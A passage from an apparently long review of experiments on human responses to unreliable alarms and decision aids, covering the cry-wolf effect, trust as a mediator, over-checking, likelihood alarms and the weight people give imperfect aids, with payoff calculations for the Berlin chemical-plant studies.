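These results show how a group average can resemble matching. In the 0.3 group, suppose the five people who ignored nearly all the red lights answered none, and the one who answered nearly all answered every one. With five others at 47 percent, the group average is 30 percent, exactly what matching would produce, although hardly anyone need have answered at that rate. The same calculation gives 15 percent for the 0.1 group and 47 percent for the 0.5 group.

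Outside the 0.5 group, where no policy was best, 28 of the 44 participants did what earned the most points. Two did the opposite, answering nearly every red light although 70 or 90 percent were false. They may have judged the two kinds of error by their own values instead of by the points. If a participant felt that sending a bad container to a customer was more than nine times as bad as a needless repair, it would be best to answer every red light even at a PPV of 0.1. The experimenters set the points, but they also told participants to imagine being in charge of quality at a chemical plant.

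That explanation does not work for the 14 mixed responders in those four groups. Someone who thinks misses are worse has a lower threshold, but should still answer all the red lights or none. Answering a few gave mixed responders no information, because they received no feedback on single decisions after practice. They could not have found a pattern either, because the sequence of true and false alarms was random. A repair might lose fewer points during a lull between two orders, but at a PPV of 0.3 it is 1.6 points worse than ignoring the light even if it takes no time.

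Answering some red lights and ignoring others could lose a participant many points. A participant in the 0.3 group saw about 47 red lights in a block of 100 containers. Ignoring them all would earn about 38 points on average, but answering 47 percent of them would earn only about 2. To make up the difference, the participant would have to send about 24 more correct orders, nearly a third of the usual number in a block.

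Manzey and colleagues suggest that mixed responders were reluctant to do nothing about an alarm and chose a compromise between taking alarms seriously and getting on with the orders. Such a compromise would be deliberate but not rational. The response rates fit this explanation, since mixed responders answered more red lights than were true in all four groups that had them. In the 0.3 group, however, the difference between 47 and 30 percent was based on only five people and was not statistically significant.

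Manzey and colleagues find it "particularly remarkable" that 16 participants with PPVs of 0.5 or less used a mixed strategy, but only nine of them were in groups where mixing lost points. Those groups had PPVs of 0.1 and 0.3, and 12 other people in them ignored nearly all the red lights. The remaining seven who mixed were in the 0.5 group, where the points for containers favoured neither choice. Responding to red lights at random there would have lost them nothing except a little time for orders.

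### When silence was probably wrong

In the 0.9 group, 81 percent of the containers were bad, so the system missed many of them, and only 41 percent of the green lights were correct. Even with a green light, a container was more likely to be bad than good. Repairing it gained 0.36 points on average and letting it through lost 0.36, so the best policy for this group was to repair every container, whatever the light showed.

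Only two of the ten participants acted on every green-light container, as the best policy required. The others let at least some through, although they had practised with the system and had seen a table of its errors. Treating "container ok" as a reason to act is an odd way to use an alarm system, and it may not have occurred to them. All ten correctly responded to nearly every red light, but they would have done the same if they had obeyed the lights without any calculation. The perfect record of the 0.9 group is therefore weaker evidence of rational consideration than the results of the 0.1 and 0.3 groups, where the best policy was to disobey.

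In the other four groups, participants repaired fewer than 10 percent of the green-light containers. In the 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 groups, everyone relied on the green lights almost completely, although between half and nine-tenths of the red lights were false. These participants judged each light by its own record, as the expected-value rule requires. General suspicion of the system would probably have made them doubt the green lights too.

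### Learning or repetition

Participants' behaviour also became more extreme with time. From the first block to the second, those with unreliable alarms answered fewer of them, those with reliable alarms answered more, and participants made slightly more correct decisions. They already knew the figures and got no feedback on single containers, so they had learned nothing new about the alarm. But they saw their overall results after the first block, and some may have used them to work out a better policy.

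Habit is another possible explanation, since a participant who began by ignoring two-thirds of the red lights could gradually ignore more of them through repetition alone. The experimenters could have told the two explanations apart by changing the PPV or the points halfway through, but both stayed the same for each participant throughout.

The buzzer that marked wrong responses during practice could have started such a habit. Participants in the 0.3 group heard it after seven in ten of the red lights they answered, but only three in ten of those they ignored. The table of true figures would then only have confirmed what they were already doing.

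### Why the two groups of students differed

The choice of PPVs explains part of the gap between the 10 percent of participants who were extreme responders in Bliss and colleagues' experiment and the 63 percent in Berlin. Participants who match their response rate to a PPV of 0.1 or 0.9 also count as extreme responders, and Bliss and colleagues used no PPVs so close to 0 or 1. In the Berlin groups with PPVs from 0.3 to 0.7, 17 of 34 participants were extreme responders, still five times the share that Bliss and colleagues found.

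Bliss's later experiments suggest that the difference comes more from the task than from the participants. Manzey and colleagues summarise a review that Bliss published in 2003, covering PPVs between 0.5 and 0.75. When participants could check the alarms, between 0 and 12 percent of them were extreme responders. When they could not, the share was as high as 52 percent, almost the same as in Berlin.

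The Berlin procedure helped participants find the best policy in three ways. The practice block let them hear how often each choice was wrong. The table of true figures removed any doubt about the PPV, so they didn't need to keep testing the alarm or wonder whether it would improve. The points specified how much each mistake counted. Without points, a student has to decide how bad it is to ignore a true cockpit alarm, and responding to about as many alarms as are true may seem a fair way to respect the alarm and still do the main task. None of these experiments varied the three kinds of help separately, so it is impossible to say which mattered most.

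If the help made the difference, the Berlin result shows what people can do under good conditions more than what they usually do. Operators at work rarely see a table of their alarm's errors, and many get no immediate buzzer when they ignore a true alarm.

Manzey and colleagues conclude from their results that if an alarm cannot be checked and its PPV is above 0.5, there is no real need for a human decision, because people answer nearly all such alarms anyway and a machine could do it for them. If the PPV is lower and a miss would be disastrous, they want operators to be ordered to answer every alarm, as pilots usually are with the system that warns them of a collision with another aircraft. An operator who ignored most of these alarms might make the most correct decisions but would not be maximising safety. However, when a miss is that much worse than answering a false alarm, the response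 threshold would be far below 0.5, and an operator who weighed the two errors properly would not need the order. The order is therefore mainly a safeguard against operators who try to make as few errors as possible without considering how serious each one is.

### Whether trust explains compliance

If false alarms reduce compliance by reducing trust, then trust is a mediator. The alarm's reliability should then affect compliance much less among people who trust the alarm equally.

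To test this, Wiczorek and Manzey asked participants to mark their trust in the red lights on a 20-centimetre line. They used the marks made just before the second block to predict responses in that block. Trust had a correlation of 0.30 with perceived reliability and 0.35 with the response rate. From these figures and the correlation of 0.65 between perceived reliability and responses, it is possible to estimate how much of the effect passed through trust. With perceived reliability held constant, the effect of trust on responses, in standard deviations, is

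(0.35 − 0.65 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.30²) = 0.17

The indirect effect through trust is then 0.30 × 0.17, or about 0.05, out of a total effect of 0.65. Wiczorek and Manzey accordingly found no mediation by trust, although an effect as small as 0.17 would be hard to detect in a sample of 56 people.

A more serious problem with the measure is that participants may mostly have been rating how predictable the alarm was, as Wiczorek and Manzey suggest. Average trust was lowest at a PPV of 0.5 and higher on both sides, including at 0.1, where nine out of ten red lights were false. A person can be confident that a red light is false, report high trust and then ignore it. With such answers, high trust goes with few responses in one group and many in another, so the overall correlation is bound to be weak. The result is evidence that people do not simply obey alarms they find predictable, but we can learn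 little from it about trust in the usual sense, the belief that an alarm is correct.

Wiczorek and Manzey also cite a 2009 study in which Bustamante used structural equation models, a statistical method for estimating several links in a causal chain at once. Bustamante, too, found little evidence that trust mediated the effect of an alarm's characteristics on people's responses.

Later experiments found that trust played a larger role. In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* (Chancey, 2013), 44 participants flew a simulated aircraft and responded to a signalling system that was right 90 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in another. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. Trust partly explained why participants agreed more often with the more reliable system. It did not explain how quickly they responded, or why false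 alarms and misses affected them differently.

*The Role of Trust as a Mediator* (2015), the journal article on this experiment, advises caution about treating trust as the main link between a system's errors and people's responses, and suggests that other factors may predict responses better. A common weakness of such research is that people may rate their trust to fit what they have just done. The researchers partly addressed this by measuring trust halfway through the session, before some of the behaviour it was supposed to explain. However, a participant who had agreed with nearly every signal in the first half might report high trust for that reason and then carry on agreeing out of habit.

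Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, proposed that trust matters only when people have an obvious choice and something to lose. They repeated the flight experiment with 88 participants, split evenly between high-risk and low-risk groups. This time they asked about trust in the system's performance (how well it works), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers intended it to do). Trust did mediate the relationship between false alarms and compliance, but it did not seem to mediate the relationship between misses and reliance.

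When Chancey and colleagues looked at the aspects separately, they found effects only in the high-risk group, where false alarms affected compliance through people's view of the system's purpose, and reliance through their view of its process. If compliance depends on a person's view of an alarm's purpose, which is different from an estimate of its PPV, then people under threat are doing something other than comparing a probability with a threshold. But in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, a dissertation on the same experiment, Chancey (2016) found that these views formed a chain beginning with performance. Participants apparently noticed how often the system was wrong and based their views of its process and purpose on that.

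Differences in stakes and information could reconcile the results. Participants in Berlin could lose only part of an €8 bonus and knew the alarm's true error rates, so they had little use for a general impression of the system. People who have more to lose and do not know the error rates may rely more on such an impression. This explanation is plausible but rests largely on one experiment. The difference between that experiment's two risk groups needs to be replicated, especially as the analysis tested several aspects of trust against two kinds of behaviour.

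In *Trust and Complacency in Cyber Security*, Cain (2016) had 101 psychology students supervise a simulated program that detects intruders in a computer network. The students could check its alerts. When the program was more reliable, they trusted it more and looked up less information themselves, but Cain too found no statistical support for mediation, the idea that they looked up less because they trusted it more.

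A failure to find mediation shows that people's answers to questions about trust do not account for their behaviour. This would be expected if they were comparing odds and costs, but also if they had learned from the buzzer, were probability matching, or had formed a habit. Wiczorek and Manzey treat rational consideration as the alternative to trust, but the trust results cannot distinguish it from these other explanations. The case for rational consideration therefore has to rest on how much people's responses earned.

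### Changing what people know or have at stake

A stated reliability figure can affect how people respond to an alarm even when they have better information. Bliss and Chancey (2014), in *An investigation of training strategies to improve alarm reactions*, tried to teach participants to tell true alarms from false ones by the sensor activity that preceded them. In one experiment, the clue was the time between the sensor activity and the alarm. Each of the 56 participants practised judging time intervals by repetition alone, with feedback on their accuracy, or with feedback and a method of dividing the interval into smaller parts.

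The type of practice made no difference to how participants reacted to alarms. To the researchers' surprise, they went by the reliability figure the experimenters had given them. This is some evidence against pure habit, since a habit would not depend on a figure that someone had just been told. But it is poor evidence of rationality, because if the interval helped to identify false alarms, the best response was to combine it with the stated reliability. Perhaps participants found the intervals too hard to judge, in which case the stated figure was the more sensible guide. In another experiment by Bliss and Chancey, trained participants reacted faster and more appropriately, so people can learn to use such clues.

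Alarms can also indicate how reliable they are. A likelihood alarm has several levels, such as "possible" and "probable", each with its own PPV. If 30 of 100 alarms are true and the Berlin points apply, ignoring all of them gains 80 points. Now suppose the system labels 40 of the alarms "probable", of which 24 are true, and the other 60 "possible", of which six are true. Answering the "probable" alarms gains 16 points and ignoring the rest gains 96, for a total of 112. The best response rate in this case is therefore 40 percent, rather than 0 or 100 percent.

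People use the extra levels. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared a binary alarm with likelihood alarms of three and four stages. Participants made the fewest wrong decisions with four stages. The mixed responders in the chemical plant may likewise have been trying to pick out the true alarms, a reasonable aim, but their task gave them no way to do so.

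There is less evidence about whether operators weigh the consequences of responding to an alarm or ignoring it. Bliss's dissertation found that the criticality of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task both had modest but statistically significant effects. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Bliss and Dunn in which a heavier workload made the cry-wolf effect considerably stronger. Participants could have been weighing the alarms against their other work, but they may also have had less attention to spare for the alarms.

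Fallon (2004), in *Combating Cry Wolf*, found that people reacted more appropriately to spoken alarms that sounded urgent, which weakened the cry-wolf effect. This result is also hard to interpret. Listeners may take an urgent voice as a sign that a mistake would have serious consequences, and consider that when they respond. But an urgent voice also attracts attention by itself, as a shout does, and could make them respond before thinking. To test whether people weigh the consequences, an experimenter would have to keep the sound the same and change only the penalty for a miss.

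Payoffs may affect compliance. Getty and colleagues' participants still responded quickly when 39 percent of warnings were true, under payoffs that rewarded speed. In the Berlin experiment, where both mistakes carried the same penalty, 16 of the 35 people with PPVs of 0.5 or less ignored nearly all the alarms, but nobody in the groups with PPVs of 0.7 and 0.9 did. People seem to have kept responding at lower PPVs in the experiment that rewarded speed. But the tasks and participants were different, and one experiment measured response times while the other measured response rates, so the payoffs may not be the reason.

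## Experiments with alarms that can be checked

When participants in the Berlin chemical plant could only guess whether a red light was true, they mostly ignored unreliable alarms. Manzey and colleagues then ran three more experiments in the same plant, but let participants look at a container's data before deciding. Hardly anyone ignored the alarms in these experiments, and participants kept checking even when nine in ten alarms were false.

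A check is useful only if it changes what the operator does. An operator who would otherwise ignore the alarm benefits from a check when the alarm is true, and one who would otherwise respond benefits when it is false. If G is the gain from responding to a true alarm and F is the loss from responding to a false one, a check that always shows the truth is worth the smaller of

PPV × G and (1 − PPV) × F

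The operator should check the alarm when this is more than the time is worth. In Berlin, a correct decision earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2, so G and F were both 4. A check was therefore worth 0.4 points at a PPV of 0.1 or 0.9, 1.2 points at 0.3 or 0.7, and 2 points at 0.5.

### An eight-second check

In the first of the three experiments, 80 students worked in five groups of 16, with the same five PPVs as before. To check a container, they clicked a button, picked the container from a list and waited two seconds for a coloured image of its heat distribution, which always showed whether the container was bad. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on orders. If they neither started a check nor clicked the repair button within five seconds, the container went through unchanged.

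Checking was the most common response to red lights at every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7. Of the 32 people with a PPV of 0.1 or 0.3, only two ignored more than half of the red lights in the second block, and nobody ignored 90 percent. When people could not check, 12 of the 23 at the same PPVs had ignored at least 90 percent. People also ignored red lights less often in the second block than in the first. A cry-wolf effect should have had the opposite result, since participants with a PPV of 0.1 had seen about 76 false alarms by then, including those in the practice block.

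At a PPV of 0.9, participants mostly repaired containers without checking them first, but only five of the 16 people in that group did so for nearly every red light in the second block. The other 11 did so for 23 to 82 percent of red lights and checked the rest.

Participants with the least reliable alarms therefore made the most accurate decisions after a red light. They were right 98 percent of the time at a PPV of 0.1 and 95 percent at 0.3, but only 82 percent at 0.7 and 87 percent at 0.9. At 0.9, they would have done slightly better, at 90 percent, by repairing every container without looking, perhaps because some containers left the control station while they were busy with an order.

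### Whether the checks paid

Manzey and colleagues call the behaviour at low PPVs "over-checking", because it took time from the orders and usually only confirmed that the alarm was false. They did not calculate whether it lowered participants' scores, but their figures allow a rough estimate.

In the experiment without checks, people whose alarms had PPVs of 0.5 or less earned about 0.14 points per second from orders, so eight seconds were worth about 1.1 points.

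The actual loss of orders gives a lower estimate of the points lost per check. With checks available, people with the same PPVs sent about 60 correct orders per block, 14 fewer than without checks, and so lost 21 points. They saw 42 to 53 red lights per block and checked most of them, along with some green ones, so each check seems to have lost them only 0.4 to 0.5 points. The table shows the points gained or lost per check under each estimate.

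| PPV | Best response without a check | Value of a check | Net result if it costs 1.1 points | Net result if it costs 0.45 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ignore | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.05 |
| 0.3 | Ignore | 1.2 | +0.1 | +0.75 |
| 0.5 | Either | 2.0 | +0.9 | +1.55 |
| 0.7 | Repair | 1.2 | +0.1 | +0.75 |
| 0.9 | Repair | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.05 |

If each check deducted 1.1 points, checking roughly broke even at a PPV of 0.3 and was a mistake at 0.1. Someone in the 0.1 group who checked all 42 red lights in a block would have lost about 30 points, as much as 20 correct orders earn. If each check deducted 0.45 points, the same person would have lost only about 2 points, and "over-checking" would overstate the mistake.

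### Longer checks and more work

In the next experiment, 60 students had to check both the temperature and the pressure of a container, which took about 14 seconds. At 0.14 points per second, the time for such a check would be worth 2 points, which is also the most a check could be worth at any PPV, so participants who valued their time at this rate would have had no reason to check anything.

Participants checked nearly as much as in the eight-second experiment. Checks of red lights fell slightly, and checks of green lights fell more clearly. Checking was still the most common response at PPVs from 0.1 to 0.7, and only three of the 60 participants ignored more than 80 percent of red lights.

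Participants may have seemed indifferent to the longer checks because they lost little by making them. They sent an average of 59 correct orders, the same as in the first block of the eight-second experiment. They may have worked faster between checks, or the next container may have waited until they finished, which would have left more time for orders. Either way, the lower estimate of what participants lost with each check is probably more accurate.

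The last experiment went back to easier checks but gave its 60 participants a third task. They had to replace the coolant in parts of the plant by opening and closing valves in a set order. Each replacement took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points.

With this extra work, people ignored alarms again. At a PPV of 0.1, participants ignored most red lights, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90 percent. At 0.7 and 0.9, participants most often repaired the container without checking. They still checked most red lights only at 0.3 and 0.5. They also trusted green lights more, checking about 9 percent of them when 7 percent were wrong, compared with about 40 percent in the eight-second experiment.

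Other researchers have found both parts of this pattern. Bliss and Dunn's busier participants also ignored unreliable alarms more often. Manzey and colleagues cite studies by Biros and colleagues (2004) and McBride and colleagues (2011) in which busier people complied more with decision aids that were right 60 to 70 percent of the time. Being busy seems to make people favour whichever quick response is more likely to be right.

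Participants ignored more of the unreliable alarms and obeyed more of the reliable ones. If they had run out of attention, they should have ignored more alarms at every PPV. The result is some of the better evidence that people take an alarm's reliability into account. But a buzzer had marked their mistakes during practice, as in the first experiment, so each group could also have learned a different habit and fallen back on it when busy.

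It is less clear that they were weighing the points they would lose by checking. Participants with three tasks earned about 163 points per block from orders and coolant, compared with about 92 from orders alone in the eight-second experiment, so each second away from those tasks lost them about 1.8 times as many points. Lengthening the check from eight to 14 seconds should have increased the loss by almost the same factor, but it had far less effect than adding the coolant task. People may notice a row of waiting valves more readily than six extra seconds in a check they have already started. But if containers waited during the longer checks, participants were right to treat the two changes differently.

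### Why people risk a needless repair but not a miss

Participants in the 0.9 group who repaired a container without looking had a 10 percent chance of repairing a good one and losing 2 points. Participants in the 0.1 group who ignored a red light had the same chance of losing 2 points by letting a bad container through. In the eight- and 14-second experiments, people in the 0.9 group often took the risk, but people in the 0.1 group rarely did.

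Time savings can't explain this difference. Repairing a container takes a moment and ignoring it takes none, so skipping the check saved slightly more time in the 0.1 group. A rational operator would, if anything, have checked more at 0.9. The difference shrank when participants had three tasks, but they still checked more red lights at a PPV of 0.3 than at 0.7, even though the risk of a mistake without a check was 30 percent in both groups.

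The chemical plant story may have made misses seem worse than they were under the point system. Günzler and Manzey (2013), in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, tested this by giving participants a low-risk monitoring task and calling the alarm an "assistant system". Its cues were correct 90 percent of the time for one group and 10 percent for the other. The group with the unreliable cues again put much more effort into checking, in almost exactly the same pattern as in the plant task, so the asymmetry does not depend on a dangerous setting or on the word "alarm".

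Participants may still have brought a general dislike of misses to the experiment. If a check lost them 1.1 points, checking at a PPV of 0.1 was worthwhile for anyone who felt that letting a bad container through was at least 11 points worse than repairing it, instead of 4. At a PPV of 0.9, the same person should still have repaired containers without checking. This view is not extreme, and it would make the whole pattern rational by the participants' own values.

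However, it conflicts with what people did when they could not check. At a PPV of 0.5, anyone who minded misses that much should have answered every red light, but only one of the 12 people in that group came close to doing so. The conflict largely disappears if each check reduced the score by only about 0.45 points. At PPVs of 0.1 and 0.9, people would then have earned almost the same whether or not they checked, and even a slight dislike of misses could have determined which they did.

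Manzey and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people mind a mistake less if they made it by following an automatic system than by ignoring one. They liken this to "action bias", a term from research on football goalkeepers, who usually dive for penalties even though staying in the middle would often be better. But following a system is different from taking action, and participants' responses to green lights help to distinguish the two.

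In the 0.9 group, 59 percent of green lights were wrong. People with a bias towards action should have repaired many of these containers without checking, but in the eight-second experiment almost nobody did. A preference for following the system fits that result better, but it does not explain why participants checked about 40 percent of green lights when only 7 percent were wrong, since they could have followed the system by doing nothing. Such a check was worth about 0.3 points, less than either estimate of the points lost by checking. These checks suggest that people dislike misses, whether or not they also dislike contradicting a machine.

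In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), Wiczorek and Meyer found more evidence of this dislike. They showed 72 students blurry pictures of nine digits for one second each, and an automatic system indicated whether the number 3 was present. For half the students, the task was cancer screening with an alarm system that gave red and green cues. The other half sorted "tissue A" from "tissue B" with a decision aid in two shades of blue. Students earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 2 for looking at the picture again for three seconds.

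Students looked again more often after a cue that the 3 was absent than after a cue that it was present, even when both cues were right 80 percent of the time. The cancer story also increased checking, but mainly for students whose system gave many false alarms. Unlike Günzler and Manzey's result, this suggests that the setting matters somewhat.

Students showed a similar preference in the tissue version, which didn't mention cancer, but they may have had another reason for it. If they spotted a 3 in the first second, they could be fairly sure it was there, but if they saw none, they might have missed it. Looking again more often after an "absent" cue therefore made sense even for students who thought both mistakes equally bad.

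### Alarms that indicate their own reliability

Operators would need fewer checks if they knew which alarms were doubtful. They can tell with likelihood alarms, which Sorkin and two colleagues proposed in 1988. Readings just above the lowest threshold set off a warning, which is often false, and higher readings set off an alarm, which is usually true.

In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) compared such a system with an ordinary alarm. Thirty students flew a simulated aircraft while a second screen, at a right angle to the first, warned of engine trouble. They could press a key to see the oil temperature and pressure before deciding whether to reset the engine. Each student used both systems for 30 minutes, and each system gave 18 true alarms and 82 false ones.

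With the ordinary alarm, students looked at the engine data for 54 percent of alarms. This is far less than in Berlin, where people checked almost everything at similar PPVs. The points explain some of the difference. A student who checked a true alarm and reset the engine earned 3 points, while ignoring it lost 3. A check of a false alarm earned nothing overall, while ignoring it earned 1. Checking was therefore the better choice if

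PPV × 6 > (1 − PPV) × 1

which means a PPV above one in seven, or 14 percent. The actual PPV was 18 percent, so a check was worth only about a quarter of a point more than ignoring the alarm, before counting any harm to the flying. Looking at about half of the alarms was never the single best policy, but it cost the students little.

The likelihood system divided the same 100 alarms into 16 marked "danger", of which 14 were true, and 84 marked "warning", of which four were true. To score the most points, students should have checked every "danger" alarm and no "warning" alarms. They checked 80 percent of true alarms, up from 56 percent, and 27 percent of false ones, down from 54 percent. This was a large improvement, but they still checked 37 of the 100 alarms. Even if those included all 16 "danger" alarms, about 21 were "warning" alarms, nearly all of them false.

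A heavier workload reduced checking here too, from 51 to 40 percent of alarms across both systems. The likelihood system helped busy students most in finding true alarms.

Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014) reports a Berlin experiment that tested likelihood alarms with and without checks. The 60 participants inspected containers as before and received 68 alerts per 100 containers. In the ordinary system, all 68 were red alarms, and 43 percent of them were true. The likelihood system divided them into 16 red alarms, 88 percent of them true, and 52 amber warnings, 29 percent true.

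| Alert | PPV | Repaired, no checks possible | Repaired without checking, checks possible | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | 0.43 | 70% | 1% | 92% |
| Likelihood warning | 0.29 | 31% | 1% | 92% |
| Likelihood alarm | 0.88 | 99% | 63% | 37% |

When participants could not check, the likelihood system helped them make fewer wrong decisions. A wrong decision of either kind lost them 2 points, so the best policy was to answer every alarm and no warnings. They answered almost every alarm, but also nearly a third of the warnings. That looks like probability matching, but the average may again come from a mixture of extreme responders.

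When participants could check the alarms, they made equally few wrong decisions with both systems. The likelihood system mainly saved time. Its users made about 54 checks per block, compared with about 63 for users of the ordinary alarm, and they sent more correct orders.

How often participants checked is also a clue to how much people think about consequences. Correct decisions about containers earned nothing in this experiment, so the difference between a right and a wrong decision was 2 points, compared with 4 in the earlier Berlin experiments. At the same PPV, a check was therefore worth half as much. Participants still checked 92 percent of warnings, which suggests that their checking depended more on doubt about the alarm than on the number of points at stake. Testing the same participants with different stakes would provide better evidence.

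### How many levels people use

Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether having more than two kinds of alert would help further, using the same 68 alerts but without checks. Their system had four stages, including the green light. Participants answered all 16 of the most reliable alerts, 12 of the 18 with a PPV of 0.5, and only one of the 34 with a PPV of 0.18. If they had been matching, they would have answered nine of the middle group and six of the least reliable group. Reliability therefore affected their responses more than matching predicts.

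The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. Neither the three-stage nor the four-stage system significantly reduced misses, so they improved efficiency more than safety. In *The more the better*, Balaud and Manzey (2015) gave 48 participants alarm systems with three, four or five stages. Participants with four or five stages made more correct decisions than those with three, but the fifth stage did not help further.

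People may stop benefiting from extra warning levels because they treat them as only two. Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that users of the four-stage system treated the least reliable warnings almost like green lights and usually acted on everything above them. An ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold might work just as well. When the Berlin laboratory later tested such an alarm, the people using it responded to nearly every alert and missed fewer bad containers than users of either likelihood system.

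This result seems odd because a stricter alarm misses more by itself. With the threshold in the middle of the four-stage system, the alarm would catch about 23 of 30 bad containers, so someone who answered every alert would miss about seven. The original, more sensitive alarm would catch about 29. But Wiczorek and colleagues' participants answered only 38 of its 68 alerts, and since they could not tell true alerts from false ones, they would be expected to miss about 14 bad containers. Lowering the threshold to avoid misses can therefore increase them if people respond to the extra false alarms by answering fewer alarms.

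Likelihood alarms also have mixed results outside the simplest tasks. In *Enhancing decision making by implementing likelihood alarm technology in integrated displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008), 40 students flew simulated missions in which engine faults were either rare or common. The likelihood system helped them choose which alarms to investigate, especially when faults were rare. But Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit for student pilots from a traffic alert with three levels instead of two. Wiczorek and Manzey object that the levels in that alert indicated the distance between aircraft, not the likelihood that an alert was true.

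The benefit of likelihood alarms may also depend on how hard it is to check an alarm. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, 2015) reports two experiments that combined likelihood alarms with access to the underlying data. When checking was harder, the likelihood system was no better than an ordinary alarm. This is surprising if people weigh whether each check is worth making, because knowing which alarms are doubtful should be most useful when checking is hard.

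People may also be responding to the colours and words of a likelihood alarm without thinking about its PPV. Both in Berlin and in Bustamante and Bliss's cockpit, the most reliable alerts were red and had the strongest wording, so people could have answered them simply because they looked serious.

One comparison in Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. The three-stage and four-stage systems had the same yellow warning, with the message that the molecular weight was "potentially too high". Participants answered 23 percent of these warnings in the three-stage system, where the PPV was 0.29, and 3 percent in the four-stage system, where it was 0.18. They must have been responding to something other than the colour and wording. They had seen the true PPVs after practice, and may have decided that the warning with the lower PPV was not worth answering.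 But the four-stage system also had an amber warning between yellow and red, which could have made yellow seem less serious. Changing the PPV of the yellow warning while keeping the other levels the same would show which of these mattered.

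## Experiments in which operators weigh an alarm against other evidence

In the Berlin plant, participants who checked a container found out for certain whether it was bad. Operators usually have weaker evidence, such as a gauge that is hard to read, and either they or the alarm may be wrong. Experiments on this situation measure how much weight people give an alarm, and some include an alarm that people should ignore.

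### Warnings worth little or nothing

The students in Meyer's simulated production process judged each case from a continuous display, with a warning light as a second source of evidence. The light was informative for some students, but for others it was unrelated to the state of the process, so they would have done best to ignore it. Students partly adjusted to this difference, but those with the useless light kept responding to it until the end of the experiment. They found it especially hard to ignore when it was built into the display. Students with an informative light did not make the best use of it either.

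Slow learning could explain some of this, because responding to a useless light does little harm. Suppose half of all cases are faults and a student is right 82 percent of the time without the light. If a random light moves the student's criterion by 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, accuracy falls to about 81 percent, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

The effect of the display is harder to explain in this way. Both layouts gave the same information, so students who were working out how much to rely on the light should have reached the same answer with either. The built-in light may have influenced how they read the display, much as people struggle to name a word's ink colour when the word spells a different colour. But a combined display could also slow learning, if students couldn't tell whether the light or their own reading had misled them.

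Meyer and Ballas found a similar influence within the first 100 trials. One group had a warning with a low threshold, another had a warning with an extremely strict threshold, and a third had no warning. In one of the warning conditions, the best criterion was the same as it was without a warning, yet people in that condition responded differently from those who had no warning. Slow learning can explain why people fail to reach the best criterion, but not why merely having a warning system would change their responses when no change was needed.

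This early influence was not a habit formed by repetition in the laboratory. Students may have brought it from daily life, where most warning lights are informative. They may also have assumed that nobody would install a useless light, in which case they gave it some weight deliberately.

Wiczorek and Meyer found a similar problem with an aid that was merely poor. In their experiment, 80 students in Tel Aviv judged from the length of bars on a screen whether products were faulty. Half of the products were faulty. The students first worked alone and then with an aid that was right either 90 or 70 percent of the time. Half of the students also learned after each decision whether it was correct. The table converts the students' d′ scores into the share of decisions an unbiased person would get right. The best possible figures come from the two-detector model and assume that the student and the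 aid made their errors independently.

| | 90% aid | 70% aid |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 81% | 81% |
| With the aid, no feedback | 84% | 79% |
| With the aid and feedback | 89% | 79% |
| Always following the aid | 90% | 70% |
| Best possible use of both | 92% | 84% |

Students gave the good aid too little weight, and without feedback they did not do significantly better with it than alone. With the poor aid they did significantly worse than alone, and Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that the students should have ignored it. However, if the aid's errors were independent of the students' errors, even the poor aid could have helped a little, provided students followed it only when they were very unsure.

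Feedback improved students' use of the good aid but not of the poor one, perhaps because misusing the good aid led to more mistakes. Over 200 products, students who had the good aid but no feedback made about 16 more mistakes than an ideal user. Students with the poor aid made only about five more than they would have made without it, so feedback may have given them little reason to change.

Wiczorek and Meyer also tested the theory that people follow an aid when they trust it more than their own judgement. After training, students rated their trust in the good aid at 3.35 out of 5, about the same as their confidence in their own earlier decisions (3.48), although the aid was clearly better. This fits the theory, but students also used the poor aid, despite rating their trust in it at only 2.53, and their self-confidence did not predict how much they followed either aid.

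Wiczorek and Meyer suggest instead that students saw the task as teamwork. They may have felt that they ought to contribute something themselves and make some use of the helper they had been given. Wiczorek and Meyer cite a study in which even experts accepted about a fifth of the advice they got from novices. Students who reasoned like this would be responding deliberately but not rationally. However, Wiczorek and Meyer did not ask the students about their reasoning, so this explanation is a guess.

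### Whether false alarms weaken reliance

If people follow the expected-value rule, false alarms should reduce compliance but not reliance. If reliance also falls, people are judging silence by something other than its negative predictive value.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students had to keep a drifting ball in place with a joystick while watching a gauge. The gauge was hard to read because students had to add a bar showing thousands to a needle showing hundreds, then work out whether the total was within a range such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. They had to press a key when the reading left its range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Three of the four groups had an aid that sounded an alert, and the experimenters told these groups whether the aid made errors and, if so, what kind.

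| Aid | PPV | NPV | Trials with an alert | Response time after a true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.41 s |
| Misses only | 1 | 0.56 | 10% | 0.37 s |
| False alarms only | 0.56 | 1 | 90% | 1.69 s |

Misses did not affect compliance. Students whose aid missed most failures still responded at once when it sounded, as they should have. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They agreed with 93 percent of true alerts but only 35 percent of false ones.

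To assess reliance, Dixon and colleagues measured how well students controlled the ball before anything had happened in a trial. Students whose aid gave false alarms but never missed a failure had no need to look at the gauge during this time. Yet their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for students whose aid missed failures and between 98 and 131 for those with a perfect aid or none. They also detected failures less well than students who had no aid.

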